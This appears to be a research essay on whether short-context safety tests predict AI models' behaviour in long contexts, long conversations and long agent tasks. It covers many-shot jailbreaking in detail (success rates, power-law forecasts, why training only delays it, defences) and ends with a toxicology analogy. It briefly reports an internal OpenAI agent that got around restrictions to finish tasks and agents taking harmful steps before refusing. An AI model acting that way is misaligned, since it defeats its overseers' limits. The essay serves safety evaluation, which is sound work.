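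Hadeliya and colleagues give conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200K tokens. Their abstract gives about 10%, while their results section describes a gradual fall to half the original rate, or about 40%. By either figure, the short test overstated how often the model would refuse at that length.

Short-context refusal rates therefore predicted long-context rates well for GPT-5, fairly well for DeepSeek-V3.1 over most of its window, and badly for the other two models. One of those two refused more often in long contexts than in short ones, and the other refused less often. With only 44 tasks, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the large changes are probably real, but the small ones may be due to chance.

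A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become safer. GPT-4.1-nano also did half as well on harmless tasks at 200K tokens, so some of its apparent refusals may come from lost ability. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that agents sometimes carried out several steps before refusing, and that these delayed refusals were proportionally more common in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Delayed refusals count the same as immediate ones in the refusal rate, even though the earlier steps may already have done harm.

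Long-context scores also varied with the content and position of the padding, so there was no single score to predict. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction than when it was encyclopedia text on the subject. It completed fewer still with random tokens, and the fewest when the padding consisted of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast both lost ability more slowly as the context grew if the padding came before the task, which put the task closer to the response.

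### How well rankings carried over

Lu and colleagues warn that strong short-context safety "does not necessarily correlate" with long-context safety, but their scores give a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.73 across all 16 models. This measure is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Adding the document reversed the order of 24 of the 120 possible pairs of models.

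The overall correlation combines two very different groups, with a correlation of 0.90 among the eight proprietary models and about 0.10 among the eight open-weight ones. With the bare instructions, Llama 3.1 8B was safe 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. With documents, the order reversed, and the larger model was safe 26% of the time, compared with 13% for the smaller one. The proprietary models differed more widely in safety, which makes their order easier to preserve, but that can't explain a reversal as large as the one between the Llama models.

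Every model scored 100% on the stated requests of Fu and colleagues when no text was added, so the test could not rank them. This weakness is common in short tests that models have largely mastered. A perfect score doesn't distinguish a model that will stay at 100% in a long context from one that will fall to 55%.

Implied requests were harder, so the models' scores differed enough to rank them. The rank correlation between scores with no added text and scores at 64k tokens was 0.68, and 29 of 105 pairs of models switched order. GPT-oss-120b fell from first to ninth, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from sixth to second. Many of the other changes were between models with similar scores, where choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

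In the agent experiment, Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of the time without padding, and GPT-4.1-nano about 5%. At 200K tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused nearly 40% of the time, but the figures for Grok conflict. The ranking reversed if Grok's rate was 10%, while the two models were about level if it was 40%.

Rankings can also change within a few messages. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) ran 4,000 medical conversations with eight recent models. In each, a simulated user described a serious condition, said they intended to treat it without a doctor, and asked for medication advice. The user then pursued the same aim in different words in two follow-up messages, which were fixed in advance and identical for every model. The models gave unsafe advice in 26.4% of first replies and 63.0% of second replies.

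Jamil and Schmitt then ranked the models by how often their first reply was unsafe, and again by how often a conversation that began safely later turned unsafe. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.81, and four of the 28 pairs of models switched order. The four models with the safest first replies kept the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies (25.8% against 33.8%), but a higher share of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe (96.2% against 70.9%).

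*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.73 between single-turn and multi-turn scores. GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single messages and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite dropped from third to eighth. The conversations in *TAF-MED* had only three user messages, so results like these are better evidence about follow-up questions than about long contexts.

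In the three comparisons that allow a count, between one in seven and slightly more than one in four pairs of models switched order between short and long context. A customer who chose the model with the better short-context score would therefore usually have chosen the one with the better long-context score too. The main risk comes from individual models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-120b, that score well in the short test but drop much further than the others in the long one.

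### Why short tests made poor upper bounds

All 16 models in LongSafety had a higher failure rate in long contexts than in short ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the smallest increase, from 10.1% to 22.3%.

An evaluator could add an allowance to the short-context failure rate to get an upper bound on the long-context rate. The allowance would have to be 61 percentage points to cover all 16 models, so even a model with no failures in the short test would have an upper bound of 61%, which would be almost useless to a developer.

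For stated requests in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, a much smaller allowance of 11 points would have covered 14 of the 15 models at both 16k and 64k. Gemini 3 Flash would have needed 45 points, though its short-context score did not distinguish it from the others. Some allowance would be necessary even if length had no effect, since a model that passes 100 out of 100 requests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

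With agents, the answer depends on whether the short-context score is used as a minimum for refusals or a maximum for completed harmful tasks. A minimum of 80% failed for Grok 4 Fast, which refused a smaller share of harmful tasks at some lengths. The maximum held at 200K, where Grok 4 Fast completed no more of those tasks than it did without padding, because it could hardly complete anything. GPT-4.1-nano also completed less of the harmful tasks at 200K. The maximum may not hold for newer models, because it will fail if a model's refusals weaken with length in the same way but its ability does not.

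### Long conversations

A conversation gets longer with each reply, even if no one adds a document or padding. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests and measured safety at each reply. A second copy of the same model played the user. The researchers followed every branch up to the sixth reply, with two alternative messages at each step, then sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request up to the fifty-first reply.

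Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38–61% at the sixth reply and 15–44% at the fifty-first. First replies were a poor predictor of how often later replies would be safe, and a weak predictor of how the models would rank. On one request, all three models began at 100%, so their first replies did not distinguish them. On the other, Llama 3.2 3B began with a higher share of safe replies than GPT-oss-20b but ended with a lower one.

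The safe rate at the sixth reply was much more informative. From there to the fifty-first reply, it fell by between 16 and 23 points in all six combinations of model and request. For both requests, the three models ranked in the same order at the fifty-first reply as at the sixth. With only three models, that would happen by chance one time in 36, so the evidence is thin. Still, it suggests that a test of moderate length may predict behavior in much longer conversations better than a single message does.

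More than length changes as these conversations continue, but the researchers found that the simulated user's messages tended to become less openly harmful while the model's replies became less safe. Harsher messages are therefore unlikely to fully explain the decline in safety, although a user can still pursue a harmful aim through mild messages.

All of these verdicts come from one automated classifier, which may also behave differently in long contexts. Chen and colleagues found that such classifiers miss more harmful text as inputs get longer. If this one did too, the late replies were even less safe than measured.

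OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in real use in *Helping people when they need it most*, its August 2025 statement about users in distress. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly refer someone to a crisis line at first but respond unsafely after many more messages. The statement is evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations, but it gives no failure rates to show by how much.

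In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* described a new test set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on them. On a separate set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 complied with policy 91% of the time. The two sets contain different conversations, so the higher figure for long conversations does not mean that length made the model safer.

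A further update followed in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these gains don't show how often the model still fails.

The May update deals with a kind of failure that a short test can't detect. A user's latest message may look ordinary, while something the user wrote much earlier shows that it is dangerous to answer. If a tester sends only the last message, a helpful response is correct. The short test therefore measures something different, much as the stated requests of Fu and colleagues did, rather than underestimating the failure rate.

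### Long tasks and long contexts

A task can also be long because it takes many steps. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish its work, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. It concluded that evaluations should have the model work for as long as it does in real use.

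Matching the length of a task is different from matching the length of its context. An agent may work for days with a context that never exceeds 50k tokens, because its software regularly summarizes or discards old text. A lawyer may ask one question about a 500k-token case file and get a response within a minute. The lawyer's task is far shorter, but its context is at least ten times as long.

Long tasks, like long conversations, can produce more failures even if context length has no effect, because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong at each step, the chance of at least one such action is 0.2% in a 20-step task and 39% in a 5,000-step task. A long-running agent also has more time to find a way past an obstacle.

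OpenAI reported one effect that may depend on context length. Its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and a model it trained to remember them better stayed within its limits for longer. The models might have lost track because too much text came between the instructions and the current step, or the agent's software might have dropped the instructions from the context.

To help separate these explanations, a tester could stop an agent late in a task and continue it many times from the full context, and equally often from a shortened version with the same instructions and the same state of the work. If the agent misbehaved equally often in both, the length of the context at that point would probably not be the main cause. If it misbehaved less with the shortened version, either the length or something in the deleted text would be responsible, and replacing that text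 with neutral padding would help to show which.

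## Many-shot jailbreaking as a case of steadily rising risk

Most experiments that compare short and long contexts test too few lengths to show the shape of the trend. Many-shot jailbreaking is the main exception. Researchers have measured its success at many lengths, and in the best-known results it rises steadily with the number of shots. The rise follows a simple formula that can be used to forecast the success rate at long contexts from results at short ones. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that failure rates rise and then fall with length.

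### The 2024 experiments

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested five models that are now several generations old: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used three kinds of task. The first was harmful requests in four categories. The second was yes/no questions from personality tests, where the harmful answer agrees with a psychopathic or otherwise malign statement. The third was harmless questions, where the model failed if it insulted the user.

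When they counted harmful responses, they used the same final questions at every number of shots and lengthened each context by adding examples in front of those already there. A difference between two lengths therefore could not come from harder questions. Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to the harmful requests at these rates:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
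|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

All these rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 requests per category. At 1 to 4 shots, at most two responses in 256 were harmful. The classifier that labeled them was right about 98% of the time, so those two could be labeling errors. The few dips in the table are as small. For example, the drop from 0.4% to 0.0% in the first column is a difference of one response.

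Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to their longest contexts, which had 205 shots and nearly 70,000 tokens. The continued rise is clearest for deceptive requests, where the rate increased by 21 points between 128 and 205 shots. For discriminatory requests it increased by only three points, which could be chance, so that curve may have been leveling off.

On the personality questions, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time after enough examples, usually about 128. Claude 2.0 insulted users in half of its responses at about 8 shots and in more than 90% at 256. Anil and colleagues write that the attack "doesn't work at all with 5 shots" but works consistently with 256. The claim about 5 shots fits the harmful requests better than the insults, which were already common at 8 shots.

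Some members of the team repeated the experiment with their own code on 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 shots, 31% of the attacks on Claude 2.0 succeeded, compared with 2% for the best other attack in HarmBench's published results for that model.

### Measuring probabilities instead of counting successes

Anil and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure, the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer written in advance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens to get the probability *P* that the model would produce exactly that answer. The negative log-likelihood is −log *P*, using the natural logarithm. It is 0 when *P* is 100%, 0.7 when *P* is 50%, 4.6 when *P* is 1% and 13.8 when *P* is one in a million, so a lower value means that the harmful answer is more likely.

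The negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer can show a model becoming more vulnerable long before it fails in a test. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 9.2. A tester who counted harmful answers would need tens of thousands of responses to notice the change.

Averaged over many requests, the negative log-likelihood followed a power law:

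−E[log *P*] = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of shots and E is the average over requests and sets of examples. The curve starts at *C* + *K* when there is one shot. The exponent *α* sets how fast the curve falls, because each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by 2^(−*α*). The curve approaches *K* as *n* grows. If *K* is zero, the harmful answer eventually becomes almost certain.

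When *K* = 0, the curve is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Its slope is −*α*, and *C* determines its height, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept. They found such lines for all three kinds of task and for ordinary tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, where the examples show correct answers. They concluded that many-shot jailbreaking probably relies on in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up a task from examples in its context.

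### A worked example

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, with *C* = 12, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. At 5 shots, the average negative log-likelihood is 12/√5 = 5.37, which corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean across requests) of *e*^(−5.37), or about 0.5%. At 256 shots, the average negative log-likelihood is 12/16 = 0.75 and the typical probability is 47%.

Now suppose that safety training doubles *C* to 24 and changes nothing else.

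| Shots | Typical probability, *C* = 12 | Typical probability, *C* = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 16 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 64 | 22% | 5% |
| 256 | 47% | 22% |
| 1,024 | 69% | 47% |

At 5 shots, the trained model looks more than 200 times as safe as the original. But it reaches each probability in the first column with only four times as many shots, so it is as vulnerable at 1,024 shots as the original was at 256. In general, doubling *C* multiplies the number of shots needed to reach a given probability by 2^(1/*α*), which is 4 when *α* is 0.5.

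Lowering the exponent has a much larger effect. If *C* stays at 12 but *α* falls to 0.25, the typical probability at 256 shots is 5%, and it takes 65,536 shots to reach 47%. Raising *K* can cap the typical probability, however long the context. With *K* = 3, the cap is 5%.

Suppose a tester sends the original model in this example 100 questions at each of 1, 2 and 4 shots. If every question has the typical probability of getting a harmful answer, the tester can expect 0.27 harmful answers across all 300 responses and has about a 76% chance of seeing none. The tester would probably conclude that the model is safe and that extra shots make no difference.

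A second tester measures the negative log-likelihood at the same three lengths and gets 12.0, 8.5 and 6.0. Each doubling divides the value by about 1.41, so *α* is 0.5. If the same law holds up to 256 shots, the value there will be 0.75 and the typical probability 47%, so this tester has forecast a serious failure even though the model almost never fails at the lengths measured.

Such a forecast requires access to the model's probabilities and a curve with a known form that stays the same as the context grows. Google's models did not provide these probabilities, so Anil and colleagues could not measure them.

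### Why safety training delayed the attack

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Anil and colleagues tracked how the power law changed during each kind of training. The intercept rose, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained few or no examples. The exponent did not fall, so each doubling of the number of examples still reduced the negative log-likelihood by at least as large a proportion as before.

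The researchers then trained models specifically to give harmless responses to many-shot attacks of up to ten shots, and tested them with up to 30. Again the intercept rose while the exponent stayed about the same. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its training data, then infers from the context which kind to imitate next. Safety training makes a harmful speaker very unlikely at the start, but each harmful example raises that probability, and enough examples can outweigh the effect of the training.

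Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. After *n* examples, the log-odds that the model answers as the harmful speaker would are

*b* + *γ* · *n*^*s*

where *b* is the starting value, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *s* is less than 1, so that each new example adds less than the one before. The harmful answer becomes more likely than the harmless one when the sum passes zero, at *n* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/*s*) examples. If safety training makes *b* twice as negative and *s* is 0.5, this takes four times as many examples. The formula isn't the same as the power law, but it also turns a better starting point into a delay.

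Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with Llama 3.1 8B on yes/no questions about five personalities, three of them harmful. As the number of examples grew, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly at first, then quickly, and leveled off near 100% within 128 examples, without reversing.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained to follow instructions, and found the pattern this explanation predicts. Safety training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior but had not changed how readily the model learned it from examples. In much smaller models trained for the study, enough fine-tuning also weakened the unwanted behavior itself, though larger models needed more. The fixed exponent may therefore reflect the amount and kind of training developers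 do, rather than a limit on what training can achieve.

The exponent also differs between models. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples. A curve fitted to a small model would therefore underestimate how quickly a larger model in the same family becomes vulnerable.

### Training that flattened the curve

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) that fine-tuning could flatten the curve. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of normal conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate response. They also tested a simpler defense, in which the model's host strips a user's text of the special markers that separate speakers. An attacker then has to use made-up markers, which make the text look less like a real conversation.

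They tested each version with 100 attacks from each of four datasets, using 48 shots, or 28 in one dataset with longer examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these shares of the responses appropriate:

| Dataset | Original model | Original, markers removed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
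| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave similar figures, except that it rated 46% of the original model's responses appropriate in the insult test with markers removed. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a harmless task from examples just as well.

The original model's results on the first set show that the rate of appropriate responses to short prompts can reveal little about the rate for long ones. The model responded appropriately 95% of the time with no examples and 96% with four, but only 56% with 48.

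Fine-tuning also changed the slope of the line, contrary to the 2024 results. For insults, the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood had fallen by 0.013 with each doubling of shots. After fine-tuning it rose by 0.001, which is effectively flat. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to including attacks with made-up markers in the training data. The length of the training attacks may matter as much. They trained on attacks of up to 65 shots and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested with up to 30. The flat line may therefore show only that training works over the lengths it covers. The effect of training did carry over to different content, since the model had not trained on the second and third sets of harmful requests.

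On the first set, the fine-tuned model's line still sloped downward, by 0.011 per doubling. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that harmful responses would begin to appear at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, four times the longest context they could test. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the line is extended from the reported value at 48 shots, the slope's margin of error alone puts the onset of harmful responses anywhere from roughly 240 to 480 shots.

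### Results from 2026

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested somewhat newer models with 32 to 256 shots. Without a defense, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, though the size of this rise is uncertain because 39.5% also appears among the results for 32 shots. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were more resistant, but their rates also rose, to 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 64 shots. None of these models is current in late 2026, so the results don't show whether attack success still rises with the number of shots in the newest models.

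To find the cause, the same researchers recorded the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B as each model read a harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. They compared these states with those produced by plainly harmful and harmless requests. After one example, the state resembled those for harmful requests. It moved closer to those for harmless requests with each increase in the number of examples, and by 16 it was clearly among them. This fits a steady accumulation of evidence, at least up to 16 examples.

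Their defense added one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. With it, the attack's success rate stayed at or below about 4% for all four models from 32 to 256 shots, so a 32-shot test of the defended models would have predicted the 256-shot result well.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the position of the refusal. In a test on Llama with 32 shots, it was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Anil and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that twenty refusals at the start of a 205-shot context reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. A safeguard that works close to the reply may do little when a long context separates the two.

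### From the probability of one answer to the rate of harm

The power law describes the probability of one particular answer. For a yes/no question, that is also the probability of a harmful response, but for an open question, a model can word a harmful response in countless ways, each extremely unlikely.

In the insult test, the negative log-likelihoods were above 100, so any one prepared insult had a probability below 10^(−43). Yet Claude 2.0 insulted users in half of its responses at about 8 shots, a rate that testers cannot calculate from those likelihoods. For open questions, testers can use the law to see how quickly harmful answers are becoming more likely, but they have to count actual responses to learn how often the model fails. Models that reason in writing before they answer add a further difficulty, because the probability of a prepared answer then depends on the preceding reasoning.

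The count also depends on the scoring method. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared ways of scoring several jailbreaks. One type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when they searched responses for keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged them. Two testers could therefore agree on every probability and still report very different success rates.

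### What an average can hide

Averaging negative log-likelihood over requests can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose that nine requests in ten each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, while the tenth has a 50% chance. The average negative log-likelihood is 12.5, which converts to a typical probability of about four in a million. But the model will respond harmfully 5% of the time, almost always to the same request. The average success rate is never lower than the typical probability and can be far higher.

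Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoided this problem by estimating the probability of bad behavior for each request and studying how the highest probabilities grew with the number of requests. This let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. They did not forecast behavior in longer contexts, but a tester could apply the same idea at each context length and track the riskiest requests separately.

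An average can also be smooth when individual curves are not. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raised the possibility that steadily falling averages hide sudden changes in what a model is doing. Bigelow and colleagues likewise report that their formula fits averages better than raw data. If nine requests become more likely to succeed as shots increase and a tenth becomes less likely, the average will probably still rise. The form of a fitted curve may also depend on which requests are in the set. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that when an attacker tries many variations of a request, success does not follow a fixed power law, and its apparent form depends on the hardest requests.

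### How far a fitted curve can reach

Arora and colleagues tested extrapolation by training small models on artificial data, fitting four formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve, and using them to predict the remaining 95%. The power law did fairly well, with a typical error of 6.2% of the average value. Their own formula, based on the idea of accumulating evidence, had a lower error of 4.9%.

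The other two formulas had forecast errors of 8.1% and 11.4%, although all four had errors of only 2.7% to 2.8% when fitted to the whole curve. The formula with the 11.4% error was a version of the power law that levels off at low numbers of shots. Anil and colleagues had found that this version described some of their data more precisely, so a better fit over the measured range did not mean a better forecast.

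Bigelow and colleagues predicted the number of examples at which a model's behavior would switch, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values. But they also varied an adjustment to the model's internal state that pushes it toward or away from a personality, and they made their predictions for new strengths of that adjustment. They did not fit the formula to short contexts and then predict long ones, so their forecasts are less relevant here than they first appear.

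The worked example shows that measurements over a short range can mislead. The second tester's three measurements fit *C* = 12, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. They also fit *C* = 11, *α* = 0.57 and *K* = 1 to within 1%. At 256 shots, the first set of values gives a typical probability of 47% and the second gives 23%. At much larger numbers of shots, the first approaches 100% and the second never exceeds 37%. Anil and colleagues published their curves without error bars, so it is hard to tell how tightly their data constrain *K*.

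The longest contexts tested in "Many-shot Jailbreaking" cover only part of today's range. At about 340 tokens per shot, a million-token window would hold nearly 3,000 examples, about 14 times as many as in the paper's longest test with harmful requests. The paper's power law also does not cover contexts that grow only through harmless text. Even with harmful examples, the attack failed when the examples came only from the discrimination category and the final request was for deceptive content.

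Finally, fitting a power law with positive *C* and *α* assumes a monotonic curve, so the fit can't reveal a turning point beyond the longest context measured. The raw success rates are better evidence. For Claude 2.0, they rise up to 205 shots with no convincing decline, although some later studies of other models report success falling as shots increase.

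## How toxicologists judge curves that change direction

When jailbreak success falls at long contexts, the drop may be a real turning point or sampling noise. Toxicologists have argued over the same question for more than twenty years, because some chemicals seem to have effects at low doses that vanish or reverse at higher ones. They still disagree about many cases, but they have developed ways to judge a claimed reversal, most of which depend little on biology.

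### How regulators set a safe dose

Regulators want to know how much of a chemical people can take in every day without harm. Testing that amount directly is impractical, since a harm that affects one animal in a thousand will probably not appear in a group of fifty. Toxicologists therefore start with much larger doses. According to *Phthalate Exposure and Long-Term Epigenomic Consequences*, a review of a group of plastic additives, they find the largest dose the animals can tolerate, then lower it until they see no adverse effects. They typically test three doses. The highest dose without such effects is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Regulators divide it by a safety factor, often 100, to get a limit for people.

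This works if harm never increases as the dose falls. The invented chemical below breaks that rule.

| Daily dose (mg/kg) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals harmed | 5% | 8% | 20% | 9% | 5% | 15% | 40% |

Suppose a toxicologist tests a chemical at 10, 30 and 100 mg/kg, along with a control group that gets none. Harm rises steadily over the three doses, and at 10 mg/kg it equals the control group's 5%, so the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is 10 mg/kg. Dividing that by a safety factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.1 mg/kg, a dose that harms 20% of the animals. A safety factor of 10 would have given a limit of 1 mg/kg, which harms 9%, so the larger factor made the limit less safe.

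A chemical with a plain inverted-U curve could go completely undetected. If it caused no harm at 30 and 100 mg/kg, all three test groups would look like the control group.

On a U-shaped curve, the dose at the lowest point can be mistaken for the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) even though the chemical has effects at lower doses. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* (Myers, Zoeller and vom Saal, 2009) describes one case. A high dose of DEHP, a plastic softener, raised the activity of an estrogen-making enzyme in the brains of newborn male rats. A dose 100 times lower seemed to have no effect, but a dose 37 times lower than that reduced the enzyme's activity. The experimenters discovered this only because they kept testing below the apparent no-effect dose.

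Model testers extrapolate in the other direction, from short contexts to long ones, but they rely on the same assumption.

### The dispute over low doses

The dispute centers on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. In *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals* (2012), Vandenberg, Colborn and colleagues reviewed the evidence and argued that high-dose tests do not predict the chemicals' effects at low doses. They collected hundreds of possible non-monotonic curves, covering more than 20 natural hormones and more than 70 suspected disruptors.

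Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, restated the argument that industrial chemicals that interfere with the hormone system will probably produce such curves, because hormones often do, and so do drugs that act on hormone receptors. They argue that regulators should not use results at high doses to decide that lower doses are safe when the curve changes direction.

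European regulators accept part of this. *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* (Andersson, Arena and colleagues, 2018), which is official advice to companies and assessors, says that standard studies test too few doses to settle the shape of a curve but are unlikely to miss an adverse effect altogether. Both statements are true of the invented chemical, since doses of 10, 30 and 100 mg/kg reveal that it is harmful but not that it is harmful at 0.1 mg/kg. Detecting harm at some dose is enough for the guidance's purpose, which is to identify endocrine disruptors rather than to set safe doses. However, such studies could still miss a chemical that does harm only at low doses.

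The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave a fuller answer three years later. More, Benford and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses*, started from a review that EFSA had commissioned. The reviewers had searched the literature for signs of non-monotonic curves and analyzed 179 data sets from live animals, drawn from studies with at least five dose groups. They asked six questions about each:

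1. Could the apparent turn be random variation around a flat line?
2. Could it be random variation around a monotonic curve?
3. Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
4. Is the change in one of the two directions smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve steeper or shallower than is biologically realistic?
6. Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

A data set passed a check if the answer was no. Only 10 of the 179 data sets passed all six checks, and another 36 passed five. In most of the data sets, one outlying dose group probably caused the curve to change direction.

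The third check is strict because a real effect may be so narrow that it covers only one tested dose. Caffeine, for example, makes rodents more active at moderate doses and less active at high ones. Data from three experiments failed this check, but More and colleagues accepted the change in direction as real because pharmacologists can explain both effects.

The opinion includes the case of some plant poisons that can contaminate food. They slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones. EFSA had already based its limit on the highest dose that did not slow the heart, which protects people from both effects.

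More and colleagues concluded that there is no gold-standard statistical test for a reversal. They compared the six checks with a second method, which simulates thousands of versions of a curve from the published data and counts how many change direction. The results can depend on how the simulation draws its samples. For sperm counts in rats whose mothers had received BPA, an ingredient of some plastics, one way of sampling gave a U-shape and a steady increase a 48% probability each, while another gave the steady increase a 100% probability.

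Overall, they saw no clear sign of non-monotonic effects for BPA. For DEHP, they saw a biologically plausible non-monotonic effect on testosterone levels after birth, but were unsure whether it leads to harm.

Toxicologists advise assessors to look first at where a curve turns. A turn at high doses does not affect the safe limit, which depends on the lowest harmful dose, so only a turn at low doses needs further work. This shortcut does not work for context length. Regulators try to keep everyone's exposure below a limit, whereas people use models at every length up to the full window, so a turn anywhere in that range matters.

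### What each side made of the BPA results

BPA became the test case for the dispute. In 2012, U.S. agencies launched CLARITY-BPA, a $30 million project to settle questions about its safety. Government scientists gave rats one of five daily doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 µg/kg, each ten times the one before. A control group received no BPA, and two other groups received a synthetic estrogen to confirm that the rats could respond to a hormone. The government laboratory's standard measurements became known as the core study. University laboratories tested samples from the project for more specialized effects, without knowing which animals had received BPA.

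The government scientists found little cause for concern. K. Barry Delclos of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that low doses "did not elicit clear, biologically plausible adverse effects", according to the public radio station KCUR. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, a skeptical review from 2021, supports this reading. It notes that the synthetic estrogen clearly affected hormone-sensitive measurements, so the rats' insensitivity cannot explain why BPA had no consistent effects at low doses.

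University scientists read the core study differently. Gail Prins, a researcher on the project, pointed out that half of the significant effects appeared only in low-dose groups, according to EHN's *Despite findings that tiny amounts of BPA impact health*. Patricia Hunt and Laura Vandenberg made a broader complaint in an account published by Carnegie Mellon University. Hunt said people often dismissed low-dose effects as "spurious" because they did not appear at higher doses. Yet researchers in eight studies had found effects at the lowest dose in organs including the brain, heart and ovaries.

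The final core report included a change that favored the university side. The Food Packaging Forum, a nonprofit foundation, reported that the National Toxicology Program had dropped its conclusion that BPA caused "minimal effects". The new text described effects "sometimes occurring in only one low- or intermediate-dose group".

Prins's figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. If BPA had no effect, false alarms would be spread evenly over the five doses, and about 60% would fall at 250 µg/kg or less because three of the doses are in that range. Agreement between organs is stronger evidence, but the samples came from a single project, and an accident in one dose group could have affected several studies at once.

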